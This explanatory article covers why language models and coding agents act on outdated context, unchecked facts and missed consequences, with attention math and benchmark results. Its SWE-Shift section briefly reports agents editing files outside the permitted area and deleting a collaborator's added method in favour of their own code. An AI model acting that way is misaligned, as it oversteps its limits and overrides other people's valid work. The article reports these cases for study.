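# Why language models act on outdated context, unchecked facts and missed consequences

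## What a model has to go on when it answers

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and so do coding agents, which read and change the files of a software project for a user. Many of these systems' mistakes happen even though the correct information was available in the same conversation, in a file the agent could have opened, or in the material the model learned from. How that can happen depends on what a model works from when it answers.

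It has two sources. The weights are the numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that training has fixed. They hold whatever the model has learned, and research papers call this store "parametric knowledge" or "parametric memory". The context is all the text the model can see when it produces its next output, including instructions, the conversation so far, the results of any searches and the model's own earlier output. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) accordingly defines a model as a learned function from a context $c$ to an output $y$. With $W$ for the weights, that is

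$$y = f_W(c).$$

The only other input to the calculation is a random draw among the likely continuations. A model has no access to the current time, the user's files or earlier conversations unless software writes that information into $c$.

### The weights and their cutoff

Most of what the weights hold comes from next-token training. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then receives the beginning of a passage and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so it is near zero for a confident correct forecast and large for a confident wrong one. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and the cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. A model that has to continue "The capital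 of Australia is" does better with weights that favour "Canberra", which is how it comes to hold facts. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for users, describes this knowledge as a side-effect of learning to predict text. Developers then train the model further on example conversations and automatically scored tasks, and release it with its weights fixed.

Training scores a model only on how well it predicts the next token of each text. If the training data includes a 2019 article that names a company's chief executive and a 2025 article that names her successor, each name is the correct prediction in its own article. The training objective does not measure whether a statement is still true. Training also does not store each fact with a date and a source, although dates in the surrounding text can affect what the model learns.

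Developers have to collect text before they can train on it, so every model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September 2026 for the model of that name, so the model was at least two months out of date at release. Anthropic has promised not to retire it before September 2027, and by then its weights will be more than a year out of date. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a much earlier cutoff, August 2023, for Claude Opus 3.

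Training data also has thinner coverage of the last months before its cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years. A collection of text that ends in June will contain far less about May than one that ends two years later. Anthropic lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately from the date when the training data ends, although for Fable 5.1 the two coincide.

### The context and the agent loop

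A model's weights stay the same from one call to the next, but its context changes. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to a working memory, as distinct from the model's training text. The maximum length of the context is called the context window. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic puts at about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The model carries nothing over between calls, so a chat program sends the entire conversation again with each new message. The model appears to remember earlier messages because it reads the whole transcript again each time.

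An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and acting again. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) credits the ReAct method with formalizing this loop. The model can only produce text, so software called the harness executes its actions. The harness also supplies the tools and assembles the context. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model.

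*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a project. The harness builds a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the permissions in force, the current working directory and the user's request. The model responds with a tool call, a command to print README.md. The harness runs the command, appends the command and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The text a tool returns is called a tool observation. The cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model writes a message to the user instead. When the user replies that the diagram lacks a bike shed, the harness appends that reply to the prompt and the loop resumes.

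Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, write the context before step $t$ as

$$C_t = (p,\; a_1, o_1,\; a_2, o_2,\; \ldots,\; a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

The context starts with the prompt $p$, followed by a pair for each step so far: the action $a_i$ that the agent took at step $i$ and the observation $o_i$ that came back. New pairs are added at the end, and the rest normally stays unchanged. Bolin points out that Codex deliberately begins each new prompt with an exact copy of the previous one. The provider can reuse the computation it has already done on a prompt, but only up to the first difference, so an edit near the top would force it to process everything after that point again. Codex therefore records a change as a new message where it can. If the user moves to another directory halfway through a session, the harness appends a note of the new directory and leaves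 the earlier note in place. The model then has to work out from the order of the notes which one applies.

A file's contents in the transcript are also a dated copy. Liu and colleagues call tool observations snapshots and "not live views of external resources". The text of README.md in the example shows the file as it stood when the command ran. If a colleague rewrites the file a minute later, the copy becomes stale, meaning that it was correct when recorded but no longer matches its source. The agent's own edits have a similar effect. After an edit, the transcript contains the original text and, further down, a command that changed part of it, but it may not contain the file's current text anywhere. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, on the company's coding agent, describes another case. Programmers often keep parallel versions of a project, called branches. When the user switches to another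 branch, Claude Code sees the new branch's files, but the conversation doesn't change and still includes everything that came from the old branch.

Harnesses sometimes update or shorten the context. Claude Code inserts a note when a file that the agent read earlier changes on disk. When a transcript approaches the limit of the window, both Claude Code and Codex compact it, replacing the full text with a summary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* also recommends clearing the raw results of old tool calls. Compaction and clearing mainly save space. A summary of a stale file is still stale, and Anthropic warns that the summary may omit detailed instructions from early in the conversation. A new session starts without the earlier transcript, though the harness may load notes from files.

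*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness by its aim of giving the model everything useful for the current step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. A transcript that only grows is much better at supplying useful material than at leaving out the irrelevant or misleading.

### Attention

How much a line in the context influences the output depends on attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier parts of its context when it produces the next token. The usual form goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The model represents each position in the text by vectors, which are lists of numbers. The position it is about to write from has a query vector, which roughly describes what would be useful there. Each position the model can look back on has a key vector, which the model compares with the query, and another vector that carries the position's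 content.

The comparison yields a score. To get the score $s_j$ of position $j$, the model multiplies the query and the key entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the vectors' length, which keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights. In the notation of Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, the attention weight of position $j$ is

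$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{\ell} e^{s_\ell}}.$$

The sum runs over all positions in view, so the attention weights add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model mixes the content vectors in these proportions and passes the mixture on. It does this many times in parallel and through many successive layers before it produces a token. The model computes new attention weights for every token, using queries and keys that depend on a separate set of weights fixed during training.

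Because the weights have a fixed total, one position can gain weight only if others lose it. Every position in view keeps some weight, since $e^{s}$ is never zero. The formula also has no term that marks a line as withdrawn. Suppose a user gives a delivery address and corrects it an hour later. The two lines will probably produce similar keys, since both concern the delivery address. The newer line prevails only if training has shaped the queries and keys so that the order of the lines, or a word such as "actually", shifts the scores enough.

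The trained weights enter the same calculation. They produce the queries and keys, and they also supply facts that the model can state without the context. The architecture has no separate stage that compares these facts with the context and decides which is up to date. A model can write out such a comparison, or call a tool to find out, but it does so only where its training has made that a likely continuation.

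### Outdated context, unchecked facts and missed consequences

A model acts on outdated context when it uses information that has since been replaced, like someone who sends a birthday card to a friend's old flat after being given the new address. In an agent, the old information is in the transcript. The newer version may appear a few lines later, or it may exist only in the file or database the old copy came from.

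An unchecked fact is one that the model learned in training or assumed, and did not check against the current situation. A person makes the same mistake when they drive to a shop at six because it used to close at seven, and find that it now closes at five. The model's wrong belief comes from its weights or from a guess about the task, and the context may contain nothing about it. The model could have found the answer by searching, looking at the file or asking the user.

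A model misses a consequence when it has a correct fact but does not apply it elsewhere when it matters. People do this when they move a dinner from Friday to Saturday and forget that the babysitter is coming on Friday. Similarly, a coding agent can change one part of a program without updating another part that relied on the old behaviour. A model also misses a consequence when it can state a fact in the form in which it learned it but fails to use it when a task requires another form.

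These failures differ from inventing a fact and from lacking a skill. A model that cites a nonexistent court case has produced something with no source in the context or the world, whereas an outdated answer has a source and was once right. A model that cannot solve a certain type of equation will fail however clearly the user sets it out, but a model that relied on an old delivery address can usually copy the new one when it is the only address in the prompt. Giving the model only the relevant, current facts is therefore a reasonable first test of which problem it has.

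In practice these categories can overlap, especially unchecked facts and invention. An agent that assumes a project has a configuration file of a certain name has in a sense made the file up, but it could have listed the directory first. A call to a library function that the maintainers removed last year can produce the same error message as a call to a function that never existed. Only the library's history shows whether the model reproduced a function that once existed or made one up.

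## Picking an old value when the current one is also in view

A model may answer with a delivery address that the user has since corrected. Guo and colleagues call this mistake stale binding. A plainer name is an old-value error, because the answer gives an earlier value of the right variable even though the current value is in the same context. Answering with the billing address is a different mistake, in which the model confuses two variables.

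Guo and colleagues built Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM), a set of tests that can distinguish such errors. A program writes the updates, so it has a record of the current value, every old value and the values of all other variables before any model answers. The tests include short lists of assignments, 1,200 dialogues about a user's preferences, and logs of 2,048 operations. Each prompt contains everything needed for the answer, unlike cases in which a file changes outside the transcript.

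### Repeated overwrites

In the simplest test, the prompt sets a variable to a number and then replaces that number $k$ times, which leaves $k$ old values above the current one. Unrelated lines pad the prompt to a fixed length, and it ends with a question about the current number. Control prompts of the same length set the variable only once, so they show how much of the difficulty comes from length.

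Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered the control prompts almost perfectly. With two old values in the prompt, its accuracy was 91% at 20 lines and 70% at 80 lines. With eight old values, it was 51% and 38% at the same lengths. Longer prompts led to more errors only when they contained old values. Of the model's 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable, and the other two were numbers from elsewhere in the prompt.

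Larger models can handle more old values before they fail. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 7 of 50 prompts incorrectly. Each time it returned one of the two most recent old values, and it answered every control prompt of that length correctly. In a separate set of 36 dialogues with 256 old values each, GPT-4o returned an old value 32 times, even when it was allowed a sentence of reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly, so plain overwrites are mainly a problem for small or older models.

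Question format can affect how often a test reveals this error, even when accuracy barely changes. On ICF-Bench, another group's test of outdated preferences, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69% when it wrote its own answers and 71% on multiple choice. Old preferences accounted for 82% of its errors in the first format but only 29% in the second.

The CICM dialogues are closer to ordinary use. In one, the user says visual material suits them best, later says they prefer reading, and near the end adds that "visual" is no longer current. When asked for the latest explicitly updated learning style, Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual" and GPT-4o answered "reading".

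The original wording of these dialogues exaggerated the problem. Half of them contained a late message in which the user was "still thinking about" the old value, which a reader could reasonably take as a change of mind. On those 600 dialogues, Qwen2.5-7B gave the current value only 12% of the time. When Guo and colleagues reworded the message to mark the old value as obsolete, accuracy rose to 62%, but a quarter of the answers were still old values. To test position separately, they moved a mention of the old value, explicitly marked as obsolete, closer to the question and left the rest of the content unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the old value 37% of the time, up from 15%, while GPT-4o never gave it in either position.

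### Logs that a model has to replay

Stronger models failed on a harder task. Guo and colleagues wrote 40 logs of warehouse dispatches and software releases, in which sixteen slots each hold one item. Most lines move the contents of two, three or four slots in a cycle. A line counts only if its status is "committed" and it belongs to the production system rather than a test area. The researchers asked the models which item was in a particular slot after 2,048 operations.

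OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of the 40 questions correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and both companies have since released newer ones. In nine of its 22 failures, Opus reached the limit of 128,000 output tokens without giving an answer, so it was right in 18 of the 31 cases it completed. When the prompt instead contained a snapshot of the final slots, both models got all 40 right.

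The snapshot removes the old values, but it also removes the need to calculate. No line in the full log gives the slot's current contents, so the model has to work them out from a long chain of moves. All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an earlier occupant of the slot. This is only weak evidence of a bias toward old values, because over so many operations nearly every item passes through every slot, so almost any mistake would produce an earlier occupant. In one failure that Guo and colleagues checked, Opus correctly traced the slot's contents backward through 210 moves and then misread one cycle.

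Even a very low error rate per step can produce such results. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) models the chance of completing a task as $r^H$, where $H$ is the number of dependent steps and $r$ is the independent chance of getting each one right. At 250 steps and 99.4% reliability per step, that gives $0.994^{250} \approx 0.22$, which is about Sol's score. Mittal's measurements on nine mostly older models also show success falling sharply as chains get longer. GPT-4o-mini always completed a chain of four look-ups, but it completed a sixteen-step chain in only 7% of trials.

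Guo and colleagues also tested shorter histories in which a changed requirement affects a decision, such as which venue to book after the budget or number of guests changes. Four reasoning models each chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining responses were cut off, missing or in the wrong format, and none clearly chose a worse option. The frontier failures therefore concern long reconstructions and do not show that these models generally fall back on outdated instructions.

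### What happens inside the model

A model that answers with an old value could have lost the current one by the time it answers. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict which of 21 possible preferences was current. The probe's input was the model's hidden state where the answer begins, which is the list of numbers the model has computed at that position.

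In dialogues where the model wrongly gave an old value, the probe assigned the current value an average probability of 85% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82% for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached only 3% to 6%. The probe could therefore still recover the current value, but a probe has its own trained weights and can extract information that the model does not use.

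The next measurement concerned attention. Researchers call each of a model's parallel attention calculations a head. For each head, Guo and colleagues added up the attention on old values, $A_{\text{old}}$, and on the current value, $A_{\text{current}}$, and calculated the old-value share:

$$\rho_{\text{old}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{current}}}.$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, the average share was 19.4 percentage points higher on failures than on correct answers, after adjusting for prompt length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.8, so it may be zero. Guo and colleagues call a shift of attention toward old values "attention drift". They also compared prompts with and without a conflicting update in two Qwen models, two Pythia models and Llama-3.1-8B. All five showed this drift after the update, even when they answered correctly.

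These correlations don't show whether attention to old values causes the errors, so Guo and colleagues tested this by changing parts of the calculation. They took 120 prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had failed and renamed the variable in the earlier assignments, which left every number in place but tied the old ones to a different name. The model then answered correctly. Next they copied individual components from the successful run into the failed one and measured how much the current answer's score recovered relative to the old answer's. Copying the keys of the old assignments closed 49% of the gap on average, while copying the key of the current assignment widened it by 21%. In this model, then, much of the problem comes from how well the old assignments match the question.

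Pythia-160M, a very small research model, has only 144 attention heads, so it is practical to test every one. Guo and colleagues identified heads that promoted old values on one set of examples, removed them, and tested the model on another set. This corrected 38.4% of 73 old-value errors. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers corrected 8.7% on average, and 95% of the random sets corrected between 1% and 30%. The identified heads therefore contribute to the errors, but removing them left most of the errors uncorrected.

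What comes between the update and the question also matters, at least in Pythia-160M. When the question came immediately after the update, copying in a key from a successful run at the update's position corrected 93% of failures. When the rest of the conversation came first, including a later mention of the old value, the same repair corrected only 9%. A model can therefore register a correction properly and still fail to use it later in the conversation.

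All of this evidence comes from small open models. It supports the view that attention to old values helps cause these errors in Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-160M, but it is weaker for Llama-3.1-8B. Guo and colleagues could not take such measurements in GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8 because those models' weights are not public.

### How old values add up

Guo and colleagues explain the competition with a simplified model that has one layer of attention. It copies one of the values in the context, and the chance of copying a value equals the attention weight on it. Suppose the current value scores 2 units higher than each of $k$ old values, which all have the same score. The softmax formula then gives the current value a share of

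$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + k}, \qquad e^2 \approx 7.39.$$

The current value's share is 0.88 with one old value, 0.51 with seven and 0.10 with 63. Its score and its lead over each old value stay the same, but its share falls because the old values together take up more of a fixed total. To keep its share at 0.88 against 63 old values, the current value would need a lead of about 6.1 units, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of old values.

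Unrelated lines also take some attention, but they reduce the weights of the current and old values by the same factor, so the ratio between the two stays the same. This fits the overwrite test, where padding alone did little harm.

But dilution alone cannot explain the errors. Even with 63 competitors, the current value has over seven times the weight of any one old value. The simplified model picks a value at random in proportion to the weights, but the models in the experiments always produced their most likely next token, which should still be the current value. For a model to produce an old value instead, that value must overtake the current one at some point in the calculation. Guo and colleagues measured this in one Pythia-160M head, where on failures the strongest old value had a slightly higher average score than the current one.

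The way many models represent position makes such reversals possible. Rotary position encoding rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their place in the text. If two assignments have otherwise identical keys, their attention scores differ only because of their distances from the question, which affect the scores through a sum of cosines. Cosines rise and fall, so the nearer assignment does not always score higher. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single cosine that repeats every ten positions. If the current value is one position away and the old value is five away, the odds are about six to one for the current value. If both are five positions further back, the odds are about six to one for the old value, even though the current value is still nearer. Attention heads in real models combine many cosines and can learn to favour the latest assignment, but the encoding does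 not guarantee it.

### Redirecting attention

If misplaced attention causes an error, moving the attention should correct it. Guo and colleagues tested this with a method they call attention routing. In selected heads, at the last position of the prompt, they add an amount $\beta$ to the scores of the current value and subtract $\beta$ from the scores of the old values:

$$s'_j = \begin{cases} s_j + \beta & \text{if } j \text{ belongs to the current value,}\\ s_j - \beta & \text{if } j \text{ belongs to an old value.}\end{cases}$$

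This multiplies the ratio of attention on the current value to attention on the old one by $e^{2\beta}$ and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The adaptive version varies $\beta$ from prompt to prompt to reach a target ratio, while the fixed version uses the same $\beta$ for every prompt. For comparison, Guo and colleagues also tried a plain reminder, which states the current value in a line just before the question. The table shows the share of 960 test dialogues in which each model gave the current value.

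| Model | Type of routing | Unchanged | With routing | With a reminder |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Adaptive | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Adaptive | 28% | 93% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | Adaptive | 5% | 81% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Adaptive | 47% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fixed | 41% | 42% | 99% |

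Adaptive routing raised accuracy by at least 44 points in every model and preserved 98% to 100% of the answers that were already right. Fixed routing was less reliable and made almost no difference in Qwen2.5-14B. Routing the attention of random heads had no comparable benefit. The reminder did better than adaptive routing in the Qwen and Mistral models, but worse in the Llama models and Gemma. Llama-3.1-8B failed on a third of the dialogues even with the right answer written just above the question.

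Routing is limited as a practical remedy because it depends on a separate program, called a parser, to find the current and old values first. That program could simply print the current value itself, and its rules are made for the sentence patterns in these dialogues. Routing also requires labelled examples for choosing the attention heads and access to the model's internal calculations, which users of commercial models do not have. It is mainly useful as evidence that attention controls which value these models return.

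### Which old value comes back

Psychologists have long studied a similar effect in people called proactive interference, in which something learned earlier disrupts the recall of something learned later. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapts experiments on this effect for language models. Each prompt contains a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", and the model must give the latest entry in every category. The number of updates per category ranges from 3 to 400.

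Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of points. Larger models declined more slowly, while the size of the context window had no significant effect. Wang and Sun then kept the stream at a fixed length and varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two categories, but less than 5% of the time when asked about 46. Longer input didn't cause this drop, although a question with 46 parts is also harder in other ways.

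Telling the models to disregard old values did little good. When Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to a category, accuracy changed by less than ten points at 100 updates, and wrong answers began to cluster around the values just before the instruction. They got better results by inserting a staged exchange, made up of an invented question about the values so far, an invented answer, and a new request that introduced the remaining updates. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. The exchange makes the model disregard everything before it, so it is unsuitable when some of the earlier information still applies.

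In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models streams of the same kind and asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. At 300 values per category, the models named the first value correctly 25% of the time and the latest only 3% of the time. All 39 did better overall on first values, whereas people in similar experiments usually find the earlier item harder to recall. The gap varied widely. On a combined score with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 reached 186 for first values and 22 for latest values, while Claude Opus 4.5 reached 178 and 170.

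Chattaraj and Raj conclude that early values intrude on later ones. This appears to contradict Guo and colleagues, who found that when models returned an old value, it was usually a recent one. With four old values in the prompt, 81% of Qwen2.5-7B's old-value errors gave the most recent of the four, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The model never returned the oldest value. Wang and Sun likewise found that errors begin with the values just before the current one and spread to much earlier ones as updates accumulate.

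The finding that models return early values holds mainly for short sequences. When each category had only three values, the old values that models returned came mostly from the beginning of the sequence, with an average position of 0.12 on a scale from 0 (first) to 1 (last). In longer sequences the average moved toward the middle, which random choice among the old values would also produce. Chattaraj and Raj found that only 14% of answers gave the very first value. The study designs also differ, since Guo and colleagues asked about one variable and the other two studies asked about dozens at once. The evidence does not support a general rule about which old value a model returns. There is more consistent evidence that wrong values tend to be old values from the right category. In Chattaraj and Raj's study, these made up 56% of the errors on latest values, and in most of the other errors the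 model gave no value.

### Length without competition

Developers often attribute such failures to "context rot", a decline in performance as the input grows. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gave agents office and data tasks, keeping each task's instructions the same but varying the amount of data. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of the tasks with 8,000 tokens of data and 15% with 256,000. This drop can't be attributed to length alone, because the agent also had more records to find and combine, and the larger amount of data exceeded its context window of 200,000 tokens.

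Experiments that add only irrelevant text find much smaller effects. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested five small open models on retrieving a fact from a longer text. With neutral filler, four of the five stayed between 97% and 100% accuracy, most of them at lengths up to 4,000 tokens and one up to 32,000. Across more than 126,000 trials, the attention remaining on the relevant passage explained 35% to 58% of the variation in losses, and length explained 2% to 8%.

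Results for much larger models support the same conclusion. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), a study of memory stores, added extra puzzles to GPT-5.5's prompt, lengthening it from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens. The model's accuracy on the puzzle it had to solve fell from 44.2% to 42.0%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Because the shorter prompt was about 99,000 tokens long, the comparison cannot rule out a loss of accuracy below that length. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle retrieval test at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% at up to a million.

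*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) is the main evidence on the other side. It tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding, and found that performance fell by 14% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could perfectly retrieve the relevant information. The drop was similar when the evidence came right before the question. Performance improved when the models recited the evidence before solving the problem. Input length may therefore affect finding a fact and reasoning with it differently, and the size of the drop probably depends on the model.

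Shortening the context can also make agents less successful. Mittal compared agents that could see their full history with agents that saw only recent turns and a short record of the current state, over the same number of steps. Success fell faster with the shortened context, which Mittal attributes to the loss of the model's earlier work. Removing old values helps only if the context keeps the material that later steps depend on.

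### One requirement, stated in different ways

Programmers usually add, withdraw or change requirements after their first message. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether coding agents produce the same result when different conversations lead to the same final requirement. It ran seven models, each in two harnesses, on five tasks from real software projects. In every run, the agent had the full conversation before it started and worked from a fresh copy of the project, so no code from an earlier stage could influence the result.

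One task comes from Tracecat, an open-source automation project. The program must raise an error if a required password or key is missing, but return a default if an optional one is. The direct version of the request states both rules once. Another first asks for the old behaviour, then replaces it with these rules. Others repeat the final request, split it across several messages, or add a temporary instruction and later cancel it. Automatic tests check how the finished program behaves.

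The average success rate was almost the same for the direct request (78.8%) as across the four other versions (78.7%). But the agent succeeded on the direct request in 100 complete sets of five runs, and in 35 of those sets it failed on at least one of the other versions. In one Tracecat run, the agent kept the behaviour that the user had explicitly replaced.

Not all 35 can be attributed to outdated instructions. Agents failed in 19 sets with simple repetition of the request, 13 with cancellation, 11 with splitting and only 8 with explicit replacement. Agents also vary from run to run on an identical prompt. If an agent failed 10% of the time on any version, four further attempts would include at least one failure in 34% of sets ($1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$). Wu and colleagues do not report how often four repeats of the direct request would fail, or attribute the failures specifically to revision.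 *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) describes a similar pattern outside coding, in which irrelevant text changes a model's answers to individual questions but average accuracy hides the changes.

Wu and colleagues suggest that agents keep a list of requirements, each marked as active, superseded or cancelled, and plan their changes from the active ones. They have not tested this. The closest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues' experiments, in which a plain reminder also restated what was current. The reminder raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 41% to 99%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 42% to 65%.

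## Files and tools that change after the agent has read them

In a demonstration by Liu and colleagues, a coding agent read an online shop's configuration file, which set the minimum order for free shipping at 100. An edit that the agent did not see then lowered the minimum to 50. When the agent had to say whether an order of 60 qualified, it answered no.

In an old-value error, the current value is in the context but the model picks an old one. Here the number 50 was not in the context, so the agent could have found it only by reopening the file. Nothing prompted it to do so, because the context stays the same when the file changes. An agent can avoid this mistake only if it routinely rereads the sources it relies on, or if software updates the context when a source changes.

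Liu and colleagues define the problem by comparing two readings of one source. Let $o_i$ be the observation that the agent got by reading a resource $R$, such as a file, at step $i$. Let $\text{read}_j(R)$ be what it would get by reading $R$ again at a later step $j$. The observation is stale at step $j$ if it is still in the context $C_j$ and the two differ:

$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in C_j \ \text{ and } \ o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R).$$

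This definition includes harmless changes. If a colleague corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, the agent's copy of the file becomes stale, but this may cause no problem. Liu and colleagues count a stale-observation failure only when the agent treats the old text as current and its output conflicts with what the source now contains.

### Changing a project halfway through a task

An agent that fails after a change might have failed without it, so *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two continuations of the same run. The agent starts on a bug report or feature request from a real open-source project. After a set number of actions, the researchers save the files, the transcript and the state of the tools, then restart two copies of the agent from that point. They let one copy continue undisturbed and, in the other, make a change that matters to the task.

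The test has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of change. In some, a user or collaborator edits the code. In others, a running process restarts, a tool's interface changes, the user revises the goal, or a test result describes an earlier state. Each scenario can be interrupted at nine points, which gives 1,080 pairs of continuations per system. Huang and colleagues checked that an agent would fail if it ignored the change, but could still succeed with the tools it had if it took the change into account.

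In one task, an agent has to add a power function to the arithmetic operations of Druid, a database. After the agent has read the list of operations, a maintainer moves them into a registry with locks that stop two processes from changing it at once. The agent then has to add its function to the registry without breaking the locks. GPT-5.6 Sol read the changed file and did so.

Such successes were uncommon. All 17 systems did worse after a change than without one. The last column of the table shows how often a system that succeeded without a change also succeeded in the matching run with one.

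| System | Undisturbed | After a change | Successes retained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76% | 16.09% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 24% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.41% | 12.09% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 29.37% | 10.29% | 29% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.50% | 7.97% | 35% |

More capable systems completed more tasks in both conditions, but they did not keep a larger share of their successes. Of the 17 systems, Kimi-K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, kept the largest share. Huang and colleagues did not test GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since released.

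### What the strict scoring measures

A run in SWE-Shift succeeds only if it passes every check that applies to it. If $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ are the results of the checks, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the score is their product:

$$Y = v_1 \times v_2 \times \cdots \times v_n.$$

To pass these checks, the agent must make the requested fix, preserve other people's valid work, avoid prohibited side effects and stay within a budget of a million tokens. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent checks would pass all five only about 33% of the time.

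In runs with a change, the agent must also complete any necessary recovery steps and look at the current state after the change and before its own next edit. An agent that happens to write the right code without looking again therefore fails. This makes the comparison between the two continuations somewhat uneven. GPT-6 Astra's 43-point drop reflects the extra requirements as well as any decline in the quality of its work, and the overall scores do not separate the two.

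Huang and colleagues also report paired success, which gives credit when both continuations succeed or when the agent has already finished the task before the interruption. Every system had a paired success rate of 0% for two kinds of change: stale evidence, and changed tools or sessions. Each system had 90 chances at each kind.

In the stale-evidence scenarios, the source that supplies evidence about the task begins to return an outdated record, while the project stays the same. To pass, the agent has to switch the source back to the current record and then query it again. In one case from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, GPT-5.6 Sol switched the source back, made the requested change and ran the available tests, but never queried the source again. Its code passed the task's tests, but the run failed because the agent lacked fresh evidence and had edited files outside the permitted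 area. In a case from gRPC, a communication library, the model never switched the source back, and its fix was also wrong.

The zeros therefore mean that no system completed the whole required procedure, not that the systems produced faulty code every time. The changes may not have caused the zeros. Huang and colleagues published detailed records of 24 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, four of which involved stale evidence or changed tools. In all four, the agent also failed the run without the change, and when that run fails, the pair gets no credit however well the agent handles the change in the other run. The zeros are a poor estimate of how often agents trust outdated information.

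Strict scoring finds damage that ordinary tests miss. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 11 of the 24 published cases when nothing changed, but in only four after a change. In five of the seven cases it no longer solved, its work still passed the tests for the requested fix. One of these five comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The agent had to make Django drop a pair of database operations when one adds an index and the other removes it. Meanwhile, a collaborator added a method that determines when such operations can be combined. The agent found the method and used it, but then deleted it and wrote its own comparison. All 39 original tests still passed.

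The agent in this case had read the new code, so its mistake did not come from a stale observation. SWE-Shift's scores combine failures to notice a change with careless handling of changes the agent did notice. They also include some failures that a project's maintainers might not mind. In another scikit-learn case, the agent put a new dependency in the right place but lost credit because it also added a test to a file it was not supposed to edit.

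A separate experiment gives better evidence that old context contributes to the failures. Huang and colleagues gave five systems a notice of the change, then added a report of the current state, and finally deleted the dialogue from before the change. Together these steps raised paired success by 6 to 9 points. Deleting the old dialogue brought the largest gain in four of the five systems, which suggests that outdated text interferes with the work even when the agent also has the correct information. But paired success still reached only 11% to 18%, so most of the failures must have other causes.

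Raising the token budget from four million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points, so running out of tokens was not the main problem. The timing of the change had a larger effect in some systems. GPT-6 Astra's paired success was 20 points lower when the change came late in the schedule than when it came early, and Claude Fable 5.1's was 15 points lower. Several open models did slightly better with late changes. A late change leaves more outdated material in the transcript, but the agent has also done more work that may need revising, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters.

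### When the user edits the code

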